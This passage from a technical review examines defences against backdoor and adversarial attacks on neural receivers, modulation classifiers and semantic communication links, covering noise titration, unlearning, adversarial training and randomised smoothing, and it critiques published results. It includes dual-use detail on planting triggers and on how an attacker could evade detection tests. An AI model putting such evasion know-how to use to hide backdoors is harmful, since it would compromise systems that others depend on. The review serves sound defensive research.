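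This result does not show that CT-BA would survive every kind of pruning. Wan and colleagues tested removing the smallest weights, but not removing the filters that clean inputs rarely activate. They argue that the latter would fail because the neurons that respond to the trigger also help the decoder handle ordinary noise and fading, so removing them would harm normal reception. That is plausible for the neurons that recognise the channel condition, but the decoder must also store the target picture, which normal reception does not need. Whether a defender could remove the picture separately is an open question.

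Zhou and colleagues' method would need changes to work against CT-BA, because it prunes the encoder, and CT-BA's trigger appears only after the encoder has finished. A defender would have to prune the decoder and measure how its output changes under different channel conditions.

Methods that inspect the source image miss CT-BA for the same reason. Wan and colleagues discuss three of them:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a fixed pattern of pixels, and CT-BA has none.
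- Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that most influence a classifier's decision, but no region of the image activates this backdoor.
- STRIP perturbs the input picture, which neither adds nor removes noise in the channel.

These are arguments from how the methods work, and Wan and colleagues report no experiments with them.

Compressing or fine-tuning a model can even activate a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* studies backdoors that appear when the user compresses a model, and *Poison-then-Hide* studies ones that appear when the user fine-tunes it. A buyer who does either should therefore test both the delivered model and the final version.

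### Noise titration

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) fed backdoored image classifiers increasingly strong random noise and measured how often the classifiers gave a confident answer. They tended to assign the noise confidently to the attacker's class. The method is based on titration, in which chemists add a solution little by little until a reaction occurs.

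The table shows the share of pure-noise images for which the classifier's confidence exceeded 95 per cent. The trigger for the backdoored models was a 3-by-3 patch.

| Dataset and network | Noise strength σ | Clean model | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
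| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

Each test took less than two seconds and needed no data, whereas Erichson and colleagues reported that a Neural Cleanse scan took about 1.3 hours. But they chose each noise strength after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed most, a comparison that a buyer with one suspect model cannot make. The best value varied from 4 to 100. They also found that a clean network became more confident on noise if it had not finished training, so a poorly trained model could cause a false alarm.

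Wan and colleagues adapt the method to a decoder that outputs pictures. The defender draws random noise δᵢ, multiplies it by a strength r, and feeds it to the decoder g in place of a received signal. A separate, pre-trained classifier then looks at each resulting picture and reports its highest class probability, ȳᵢ. The measure is the share of pictures for which this probability exceeds a threshold χ:

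π = (number of pictures with ȳᵢ > χ) / (number of noise samples)

Wan and colleagues set the confidence threshold χ to 0.8, so if the classifier is more than 80 per cent confident about 97 of 100 pictures, π is 0.97. The defender repeats the test with stronger and stronger noise, until it reaches the level at which a backdoored decoder would start to output the attacker's target.

The 0.8 threshold applies to each picture. Wan and colleagues do not specify how large π must be before the defender should reject the model, and they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They report that π approaches 1 sooner for the backdoored decoder than for the clean one, so a high value at a single noise strength is not enough to identify a backdoor. Classifiers can assign high confidence to meaningless pictures, as the 18.9 per cent for the clean ResNet shows, and low confidence to a clear picture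 that belongs to none of their classes. A defender should therefore look at the pictures as well, because a sharp image that stays the same for every new draw of noise is much better evidence of a backdoor than the classifier's confidence alone.

A backdoor that responds to a type of fading could pass this test. In one experiment, which apparently used a fading trigger, Wan and colleagues varied the noise in a channel without fading, and the attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at every noise level. To find such a backdoor, the defender would have to send encoded images through many kinds of simulated fading. For noise triggers, testing in small steps of noise strength is safer than testing in large ones, because the backdoor works only within a range around the level used in training.

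Wan and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Noise titration reveals a backdoor but does not remove it, so the buyer has to reject the model or repair it another way. An attacker who expects the test can also add a term to the training loss that makes the decoder behave normally on the test noise. Testing with encoded images plus noise would make this evasion harder, because the decoder must still respond to that combination for the attack to work.

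### Making a model forget the trigger

*Semantic Communication Unlearning* (Karahan, Güllü and colleagues, *Future Internet*, 2025) proposes a repair for systems that transmit radio signals as latent vectors. The method, SCU, is meant to stop both the encoder and the decoder from responding to a trigger. It needs the training data and a list of the poisoned samples, so it suits an operator who discovers an attack after training better than a buyer who has only the weights.

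For each signal of 128 I/Q samples, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of 64 latent values, then draws each value at random from the distribution they define. A small variance means low uncertainty about how to represent the signal. Karahan and colleagues expect poisoned signals to have unusually small variances and small reconstruction errors.

In its first stage, SCU trains the encoder to be less certain about the poisoned signals and the decoder to reconstruct them badly. The decoder's part of the loss, together with the term that protects clean signals, is

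−‖xₑ − x̂ₑ‖² + ‖x̂ₑ − x̂_ref‖² + 0.5·‖x_r − x̂_r‖²

Here xₑ is a poisoned signal, x̂ₑ is its reconstruction, x̂_ref is the reconstruction by a frozen copy of the original model, x_r is a clean signal, and x̂_r is its reconstruction. The minus sign rewards a larger error on poisoned signals. The second term is meant to stop the model from changing too much, and the third keeps clean signals accurate. The paper argues for a smaller encoder variance in one passage and a larger one in another, but only a larger variance fits the aim of making the encoder less certain.

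The second stage pushes the latent vectors of poisoned signals away from those of clean ones. It is also supposed to draw clean vectors together, but the published formula compares each clean vector only with itself. Because the vectors are scaled to the same length, that similarity is always 1, so this term has no effect.

Karahan and colleagues tested SCU on 12,000 signals from six modulation schemes, with a square-wave trigger in 15 per cent of the training signals. They define "mitigation" as the percentage by which a defence increases the reconstruction error on triggered signals. The SCU row gives the average of five runs. The paper does not list SCU's error on triggered signals, so the table gives an estimate based on the mitigation figure.

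| Defence | Error, clean signals | Error, triggered signals | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0561 | 0.0519 | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse and fine-tuning | 0.0549 | 0.0557 | 7.4% |
| Pruning 30% of weights and fine-tuning | 0.0549 | 0.0575 | 10.9% |
| Activation clustering and retraining | 0.0645 | 0.1000 | 92.8% |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.0549 | 0.1089 | 110.0% |
| SCU | 0.0618 | About 0.38 | 629.5% |

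SCU scores by far the best on this measure, although its error on clean signals is 11.5 per cent higher than a clean model's. However, a defence scores well on this measure by increasing the error on triggered signals. Before any repair, the backdoored system reconstructed triggered signals slightly more accurately than clean ones, so the table does not show that the trigger made the receiver output something false. After SCU, the error on triggered signals is about seven times as high. A repair that recovered the signals, as Zhou and colleagues' pruning did on CIFAR-10, would score close to zero.

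Retraining from scratch is a better standard for what a repair should achieve. Karahan and colleagues suggest that retraining's lower score means some of the backdoor survived. A simpler explanation is that a model that never learned the trigger makes moderate errors on triggered signals, while SCU produces much larger errors because it trains the model to fail on them. The pruning baseline could also be stronger, because it removes the smallest weights rather than the neurons that stay inactive on clean data.

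The method's second stage may not help. In a test with a single random seed, the first stage alone reached 1,891 per cent mitigation with a clean error of 0.0598. Adding the second stage lowered mitigation to 1,486 per cent and raised the clean error to 0.0613.

SCU's results also depend on the trigger. Mitigation was only 1.1 to 3.1 per cent for a faint random pattern blended into the whole signal, compared with 6.8 to 12.3 per cent for sinusoidal triggers. Karahan and colleagues attribute the failure on blended patterns to the patterns' overlap with features the system needs for ordinary signals.

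In the main experiments, SCU received the correct list of poisoned signals. When the list left out 5 per cent of them, mitigation fell from 640.5 to 81.5 per cent, because SCU treats the missing signals as clean and trains the model to keep reconstructing them. Wrongly including 10 per cent of the clean signals reduced mitigation only to 480.6 per cent. A detector that flags some clean signals is therefore preferable to one that misses poisoned ones.

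With an accurate list, though, the operator could delete the poisoned signals and retrain. In these experiments, retraining took 516 seconds, compared with 243 for SCU, and gave a lower error on clean signals. SCU's speed would matter more for a system that takes days to train.

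## Training on simulated attacks

A model can learn to resist an attack if its training examples include attacked inputs paired with the correct outputs. For example, a developer takes a QPSK recording, adds a disturbance that makes the classifier label it 8PSK, and trains the classifier to label it QPSK. To defend against backdoors, the developer adds a made-up trigger to the recording and keeps the true label. In both cases, the developer has to guess what the real attack will look like.

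### The worst case inside the training loop

Against evasion attacks, this method is called adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it the most widely recognised practical way to make a neural network robust. It minimises the loss under the worst disturbance within a set limit:

min_θ (1/N) Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, N is the number of training samples, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest change to any single I or Q value in sample i. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, describe each update in three steps:

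1. With the weights fixed, find a disturbance that raises the loss, using the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent (PGD).
2. Compute the loss on the disturbed sample with its true label.
3. Change the weights to reduce that loss.

Many versions also include undisturbed samples. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, give the two losses equal weight.

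If an attacker can change each input value by at most a small amount ε, the worst-case loss is approximately L + ε·‖g‖₁, where L is the loss on the original input and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For a recording with 256 values, each with a gradient of 0.01, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.26. Adversarial training reduces ε·‖g‖₁, so small changes to the input have less effect on the loss.

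Adversarial training is slow because the disturbances must be recomputed after every weight update. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. In an image experiment in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), adversarial training took 42 minutes, compared with 8 for ordinary training.

### What it costs a modulation classifier

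Maroto and colleagues trained two networks to recognise 24 modulation schemes at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. The table shows the accuracy of the larger one, a ResNet, at several perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs).

| Training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| On attacks at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
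| On attacks at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

The ResNet trained at −20 dB loses 24.7 points of accuracy on ordinary signals and gains 14.8 under an attack of the same strength. Its overall accuracy improves only if the attacker disturbs more than about 63 per cent of signals. For the smaller network, which lost 8 points and gained 20, the threshold is 29 per cent. An operator might still accept the ResNet's loss if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

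The case for the hardened ResNet is weaker when the channel adds noise after the disturbance. In that setting, the ordinary ResNet already reached 25.1 per cent at −20 dB and the hardened one 32.8 per cent, which raises the break-even share to 76 per cent.

Training on stronger attacks did not help the ResNet, even against strong attacks. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and recommend tuning the strength of the attacks used in training.

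In an earlier test with 11 schemes, the adversarially trained network could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the disturbance was strong enough to turn one scheme into the other. This is plausible because, with both constellations at the same average power, moving every ideal QAM16 point to the nearest QAM64 point takes about 4 per cent of the signal power. A PSR of −20 dB allows 1 per cent, which moves each point halfway. The original label is then barely more correct than the other, so the network learns little from it.

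### Disturbances outside the simulation

The training covers only disturbances within the chosen limit. For instance, rotating a signal by 10 degrees moves each sample by 17 per cent of its amplitude. That change has 3 per cent of the signal's power, so training at a PSR of −20 dB, which is 1 per cent, does not cover it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a modulation classifier against small perturbations but not against larger ones.

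In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier trained on PGD attacks against other kinds of attack. Its accuracy fell to 30.16 per cent under DeepFool and 32.12 per cent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest disturbance that changes the label. A separate network that cleans signals before classification kept accuracy at 60.12 and 61.25 per cent respectively under the same attacks. This denoiser was trained on clean signals mixed with random noise, without any attack examples.

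Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to new attacks. Their figures imply that the adversarially trained classifier was also weak against PGD, the attack used in its training, with an accuracy of at most 35 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to DeepFool, which can keep enlarging its disturbance until the predicted label changes. The size of the disturbance it needed would be more informative.

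The denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours to train, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the attacker computed disturbances through the denoiser or only through the classifier behind it. If the attacker used only the classifier, the denoiser was tested against an easier attack.

### A learned attacker for autoencoder links

Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, replaced the gradient attack with a second neural network. They used the 16-message link that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. A generator G receives the transmitted signal x and produces a disturbance, while the decoder D learns to recover the message s with and without it:

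min_θ max_φ ℓ(D_θ(y), s) + ℓ(D_θ(y + εG_φ(x)), s)

Here y is the ordinary received signal, φ stands for the generator's weights, ℓ is the loss and ε is 0.2. The published formula counts the second term twice, which only gives it more weight. Training two networks against each other can fail to converge, so Dong and colleagues added a term that penalises large gradients in both networks.

Under a white-box attack, the new system performed about as well as one with adversarial training. Under a black-box attack, whose waveform came from a substitute decoder, adversarial training failed, but the new system performed almost as well as it did without an attack. It also kept its low error rate on clean signals, whereas adversarial training raised that rate considerably.

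The comparison probably understates what adversarial training can do. Dong and colleagues attribute its success in the white-box test to training data that already contained the same perturbations. This suggests that they prepared the perturbations in advance, whereas the min-max method computes new ones at every update. They also describe using one decoder design to generate the perturbations for every system in that test. If they computed them on the ordinary decoder, the test was not white-box for the hardened decoder.

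### Text transmission and the place of the attack

A developer could simulate an attack at several points in a semantic system. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these points in DeepSC, a system that transmits sentences. DeepSC turns each word into an embedding of 128 numbers, processes the embeddings with an encoder, and compresses the result to 16 numbers per word for the channel. The paper evaluates the output with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many of the original words appear in it.

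The table gives approximate scores for speeches from the European Parliament at 9 dB, over a channel with noise but no fading. Several are calculated from the changes that Slim and colleagues report.

| Attack point | Ordinary training | Training on embedding attacks | Training on encoder attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Embedding | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Encoder output | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

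Training on encoder attacks made the system much more vulnerable to embedding attacks. Training on embedding attacks protected against attacks at both points. At the encoder output, it protected better than training on encoder attacks did, and it reduced performance on clean sentences by only a third as much. One possible explanation, which Slim and colleagues leave for future work, is that an encoder can resist a disturbance of fixed size at its output by spreading its output values further apart, but this also enlarges small changes that arrive from the embedding. Training on attacks at both points together avoided most of the added vulnerability. Under fading, both the gains and the losses were much smaller.

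An attack on the 16 compressed numbers lowered BLEU by only about 0.04, so training on such attacks could improve little. Slim and colleagues attribute the small drop to the compression. Channel noise is another likely reason. At 9 dB, it changes each number by about 0.35 on average, more than the attacker's limit of 0.3, and the system had trained with such noise from the start. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training an image link through a noisy channel already gives it some resistance to attack.

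The attacker in this test changes numbers inside the transmitter, which requires a compromised device or program, so the results provide little information about an attacker using a nearby radio. The PGD attack also takes steps larger than the maximum change it is allowed, so it jumps between extreme values, and a more gradual search might do more damage.

Adversarial training failed when Slim and colleagues replaced text reconstruction with classifying reviews as positive or negative. Three of the four defended systems gave the same answer to every sentence, which lowered clean accuracy from 83–88 per cent to about 50 per cent. Ignoring the input in this way can lower the training loss. A system that always gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, which no attack can raise. A working classifier with almost no loss on clean sentences has a higher average loss than this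 once its loss on attacked sentences exceeds 1.39, which happens when it gives the true class a probability below 25 per cent. The one defended system that still worked was less accurate under embedding attacks than the undefended system.

### Simulated triggers

Backdoor attacks complicate adversarial training because some training labels may be false. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each sample but keeps its label, even if an attacker chose that label. It can still help if the perturbation disrupts the trigger, because the model then cannot rely on the trigger during training.

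Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the kind of disturbance matters more than its strength. They tested an image classifier with a backdoor triggered by a 3-by-3 patch. Training on images with each colour value changed by up to 12 steps out of 255 left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100 per cent. Training on images with slightly shifted pixel positions cut the ASR to 3 per cent, but lowered clean accuracy from 95 to 84 per cent. Random shifts with about the same clean accuracy cut the ASR only to 45 per cent. For a trigger blended into the whole image, changing colour values worked, but shifting pixels did not work well. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two, which lowered the average ASR over seven attacks to 2.4 per cent and clean accuracy to 82 per cent.

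Geiping and colleagues simulated triggers during training by pasting small patches onto images without changing the labels. The real attack used a different patch and poisoned 5 per cent of the data.

| Patches used in training | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.7–91.8% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 91.9–92.0% |
| Pieces of other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.2–91.4% |

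Training on noise patches protected well against a noise trigger but little against a logo. Training on pieces of real images protected against both. Using optimisation to design the worst possible patch took six hours instead of about 20 minutes and hardly improved protection. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost unchanged, probably because a small patch leaves most of the image visible.

### Keeping the right label under a trigger waveform

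Sagduyu and colleagues apply this idea to their own 2026 attack on two users who share a channel. Training alternates between three kinds of update:

- A clean update trains both users' networks on ordinary received signals.
- A poisoned update adds the trigger and trains the second user's label decoder to output the attacker's class.
- A defence update adds a trigger but keeps the correct images and labels for both users.

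In a defence update, the receiver gets

y⁽ᵈ⁾ = y + h_t·x_t

where x_t is the trigger waveform and h_t is its random channel gain. The loss has the same four parts as in ordinary training.

The defence brought the ASR close to the random-guessing level of 10 per cent at every trigger power and poisoning rate tested. Average accuracy was 0.32 per cent higher, PSNR 1.01 dB higher and SSIM 9.37 per cent higher than in a system that had never been attacked.

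An ASR of 10 per cent does not prove that the labels are right, since perfect labelling and random guessing both produce it. Sagduyu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to normal, but do not state whether they measured it with the trigger present.

### Did the defence use the attacker's own trigger?

Sagduyu and colleagues write that the defence does not assume access to the exact trigger and learns from "independently generated trigger-contaminated observations". But the equation for the defence uses the symbol x_t, which in the attack equation stands for one waveform fixed throughout training and testing. They also describe the injection process as the same. The paper gives no separate rule for drawing defence waveforms and no measure of how similar they are to the attacker's.

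If the waveform was the same, the defence worked by outvoting the attacker. The decoder would see the same kind of input with the false label in poisoned updates and the true label in defence updates. If these made up shares p and d of all updates, the lowest loss would come from giving the attacker's class a probability of

p/(p + d)

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.3, that is 25 per cent, so the decoder would output the true class. If the defence updates were rarer than the poisoned ones, the attack would succeed. The paper does not state how often defence updates occur.

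If the defender drew only a new channel gain, the observations would still be independent in a narrow sense, but the defender would need to know the attacker's waveform. If the defender drew new random waveforms, each would resemble the attacker's about as little as a time-shifted copy does, and a time shift was enough to make the attack fail. The decoder could then learn to respond to the attacker's waveform and ignore the others without contradiction.

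Independent waveforms might still weaken the backdoor, as random patches did for Geiping and colleagues, but those patches left an ASR of 30 per cent. A fall to the chance level at every setting is therefore easier to explain if the defence used the attacker's own waveform. The published description leaves this unclear. Testing the defence with separately drawn waveforms, and varying their correlation with the attacker's in steps, would settle the question.

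### Where the extra quality came from

The system used for comparison never had a backdoor, so removing the backdoor cannot explain the gains in clean performance. The defence updates themselves are a more likely cause, since they may have given the networks more training or acted as regularisation by exposing them to more varied interference. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest regularisation as a partial explanation.

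The accuracy gain of 0.32 per cent is small enough to be chance variation between training runs. The PSNR gain is harder to dismiss, since 1.01 dB means about 21 per cent less squared error. The researchers do not report results for a clean system trained for the same total number of updates, or for one trained with clean and defence updates but no poisoned ones, and both would be needed to find the cause of the PSNR gain.

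### Could a defender run this schedule?

The experiment runs the attacker's poisoned updates and the defender's defence updates in one program, although no defender would knowingly run the poisoned ones. The defender cannot add defence updates if the attacker controls that program, and the attack as published cannot take place if the defender controls both the program and the labels.

The defence fits best between these cases, where the defender runs the training but some stored recordings contain a trigger and a false label. The defender could add random waveforms to other recordings without knowing whether an attack had occurred. Those recordings would need correct labels, since a defence update on a falsely labelled one would strengthen the backdoor. The defender would also have to guess the type of trigger and choose the share of defence updates without knowing the poisoning rate.

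Someone who buys a finished receiver could then run defence updates on trusted data, with no poisoned updates to counteract them. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test this order.

### Random phase rotation

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried a similar precaution against their own phase-rotation trigger in 2019. They rotated training signals by random angles so that the classifier would not learn to respond to one angle. At 10 dB, this reduced clean accuracy from 80 to 52 per cent, or to 37 per cent when the receiver also rotated the test signals. They rejected the defence because of this loss. They did not report the ASR under rotation, so it is unclear whether the trigger still worked.

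A modulation classifier needs phase because some schemes differ in little else. Ideal BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals all have constant amplitude and use two, four and eight phases, respectively. If QPSK always uses 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, a sample at 0 degrees rules it out. After a random rotation, a single sample can no longer rule out QPSK, so the classifier has to compare several samples. Rotating a whole recording by one angle preserves the phase differences between its samples, but rotating each sample by its own random angle destroys them. The paper does not specify which method it used or the range of angles.

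The loss is still surprisingly large. In the paper's main task, QAM16 and 8PSK also differ in amplitude, which rotation does not change. Guessing between two equally common schemes would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the 37 per cent may refer to the task with all 11 schemes. Accuracy fell further when training and test signals were both rotated, which suggests that the network never learned to handle rotated signals well.

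Rotation can improve a classifier's accuracy. In *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2019) rotated whole recordings from the same public collection by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They did this in training and at test time, when they summed the classifier's outputs for the four versions. Accuracy rose by about 8 per cent at SNRs between −6 and −2 dB and by about 2 per cent from 4 dB upwards. Quarter turns map ideal QPSK, 8PSK and QAM constellations onto themselves, so the rotated recordings look like ordinary ones.

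For the same reason, quarter turns would not remove the trigger. A recording with a 10-degree trigger would appear at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees, always 10 degrees away from the normal orientation. The defender has to include correctly labeled examples at angles near 10 degrees, which makes the signal's orientation less useful to the classifier. Training against an added waveform with a tenth of the signal's power leaves the orientation usable, so a receiver can learn to ignore the waveform with much less loss of clean accuracy.

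## Smoothing with random noise and its guarantees

Training on simulated attacks protects a model mainly against attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no disturbance below a certain size changes the decision, however the attacker designed it. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on them and takes the most common output as the decision. The guarantee applies only to this decision, not to the model's output on any single copy.

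### From a vote to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change as long as the disturbance δ satisfies

‖δ‖₂ < R, with R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and p is the probability, which must be above one half, that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

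Suppose a classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of a signal QPSK. The formula follows in five steps:

1. The defender knows p but not which noise values cause the other answers, so the defender assumes the worst arrangement.
2. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie in the direction of δ. The classifier then answers QPSK on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else on the other side. Cohen and colleagues show that no other classifier with the same p loses more votes.
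3. Along this direction, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. Since a share p of the copies falls on the QPSK side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the signal.
4. The disturbance moves all the copies towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and QPSK's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for very large ones. R is the largest radius that a defender who knows only p can guarantee, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond it.

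More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the noisy copies, which usually requires training it on noisy data. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67 per cent accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44 per cent, and they certified correct answers for 12 per cent of images at a radius of 3.

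### How many copies a radius takes

The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on p. They accept a 0.1 per cent risk that the bound is too high. If all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n).

The table shows the results of this formula for σ = 0.25 and images with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The last column shows how much each value would change if the radius were spread evenly over all of them, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

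| Lower bound on p | Fewest copies, if all agree | Certified radius | Same change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 0.58 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 0.77 | 0.014 |
| 0.9999 | 69,075 | 0.93 | 0.017 |

Each extra nine in the certified vote share (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) takes ten times as many noisy copies and adds less to the radius than the last. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, whereas a vote over 100 copies with no certified radius took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly.

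A vote can also end without a decision. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a disturbance that stays inside the certified radius but makes the vote nearly even.

### Votes on modulation

Kim and colleagues applied the method to modulation classifiers in 2020. They first used the noise only in training, adding ten noisy versions of each recording. With σ at 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier became more accurate at every attack power tested. Larger values made it less accurate against weak attacks. They attribute the gain to the extra training data, since the network had more weights than the dataset had recordings.

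At test time, the classifier labelled 20 noisy copies of each signal and took a vote. For one QAM64 signal that the attacker had perturbed to look like QAM16, the vote was 14 to 6 for QAM64. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5 per cent of the time. This exceeds the 5 per cent allowed at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the classifier abstained. For another QAM64 signal, perturbed to look like 8PSK, the classifier labelled all 20 copies correctly.

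Kim and colleagues call this a certified defence, but their test only checks whether the vote is clear, and they report no radius. A unanimous vote of 20 gives a lower bound on p of 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence, so with σ = 0.001 the certified radius would be about 0.0011.

The radius formula also gives the amount of noise that a useful guarantee would require in radio. A recording of 128 I/Q samples has 256 values, so the noise has an expected energy of 256σ². The largest disturbance the guarantee covers has an energy of σ²Φ⁻¹(p)². If all 10,000 copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2, so the noise needs 25 times the power of the disturbance. To cover a disturbance with 1 per cent of the signal's power, the receiver would have to add noise with 25 per cent of the signal's power, which would limit the SNR to 6 dB even for a noiseless incoming signal.

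For a recording of 1,024 samples, the noise would need twice the signal's power, which gives an SNR of −3 dB. A classifier can tolerate more noise when it has more samples, but it would have to be trained for that SNR.

### Adding a filter

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce this cost in 2024 with filtered randomised smoothing. They noticed that the modulated signals in the collection of O'Shea and colleagues have most of their energy at low frequencies, while adversarial disturbances spread over the whole band. A low-pass filter should therefore remove more of the disturbance than of the signal. They used a second-order Butterworth filter, whose power gain at frequency ω is

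G² = G₀² / (1 + (ω/ω_c)⁴)

where ω_c is the cut-off frequency and G₀ the gain at zero frequency. With G₀ = 1, the filter passes half the power at the cut-off and about 6 per cent at twice that frequency.

Averaged over ten of the 11 modulation schemes, the filter weakened the signal by 1.2 dB and the disturbance by 2.4 dB. For the other, AM-SSB, it weakened the signal by 9.8 dB and the disturbance by only 3 dB. Filtering and noise together raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 per cent under the fast gradient sign method and 18.21 per cent under PGD. Weakening the disturbance by 1.2 dB more than the signal seems too little to explain these gains. The filter may be removing the frequencies these attacks rely on most. If so, an attack designed to pass through the filter would lose less of its effect.

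The order of the two operations affects the proof. If the receiver adds noise and then filters, the filter counts as part of the classifier, and the radius formula stays the same. If it filters first, the radius at the receiver's input is

R = R_smoothing / L_filter

where the Lipschitz constant L_filter is the most by which the filter can enlarge a difference between two inputs. For a Butterworth filter with G₀ = 1, this constant is at most 1, and low-frequency disturbances pass almost unchanged. The filter therefore hardly enlarges the guaranteed radius by itself. It helps the guarantee only if the classifier labels filtered copies more consistently, which raises p.

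The paper reports its certified results inconsistently. The abstract and conclusion say that filtered smoothing outperforms plain smoothing, but the results section says that plain smoothing consistently outperforms the other models. In those results, filtered smoothing did beat adversarial training.

The noise level is also unclear. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 copies with σ = 0.001, which they call a variance. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, no radius can exceed 0.0032, smaller than the weakest attack they tested (0.005). If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the limit is about 0.1, larger than all their attacks.

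Later radio research focuses more on measured robustness than on certificates. Liu and colleagues' (2026) denoiser beat adversarial training by at least 20.58 per cent in relative terms under PGD, but it has no certified radius. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) included randomised smoothing in tests of models that recognise people's movements from Wi-Fi signals. They found that attacks succeeded far less often when the disturbances had to obey the physics of a radio channel. A certified radius covers every disturbance up to a given size, including many that no transmitter could produce, so certification may require more noise than defending against real attacks does.

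### Semantic smoothing

Yang and colleagues adapted the method to image transmission as a defence against SemBugger, their backdoor that uses four strengths of one faint pattern to select among four false pictures. A reconstructed image has no label to vote on, so they average the outputs:

S(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the whole link, from the encoder through the channel to the decoder. The transmitter adds the noise to the source image before encoding it. The defence needs no retraining and no access to the weights.

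Across five communication systems and four datasets, smoothing with σ = 0.25 cut the attack success rate from above 99.9 per cent to at most 0.89 per cent at an SNR of 25 dB, and from between 94 and 98 per cent to at most 0.97 per cent at 5 dB. The reported PSNR loss on ordinary images was at most 0.49 dB, and classification accuracy on reconstructed digits fell by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

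The noise probably works because it is much larger than the trigger. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical norm of 13.9, while a trigger that changes each value by 0.02 has a norm of 1.11. Yang and colleagues also suggest that the noise masks the trigger and distorts its statistical pattern.

The PSNR losses are harder to explain. They are measured relative to a clean system, but the backdoor alone had already lowered PSNR. In all 40 combinations of system, dataset and SNR, the reported PSNR of the backdoored system is higher with the defence than without it. For the JSCC design on CIFAR-10 at an SNR of 25 dB, for instance, it is 30.94 dB with the defence and 29.05 dB without. Adding noise to the input of an unchanged network should not improve its output this consistently. Yang and colleagues may have measured the defence's PSNR loss on clean systems, in which case a user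 of a backdoored system would lose PSNR to both the backdoor and the defence.

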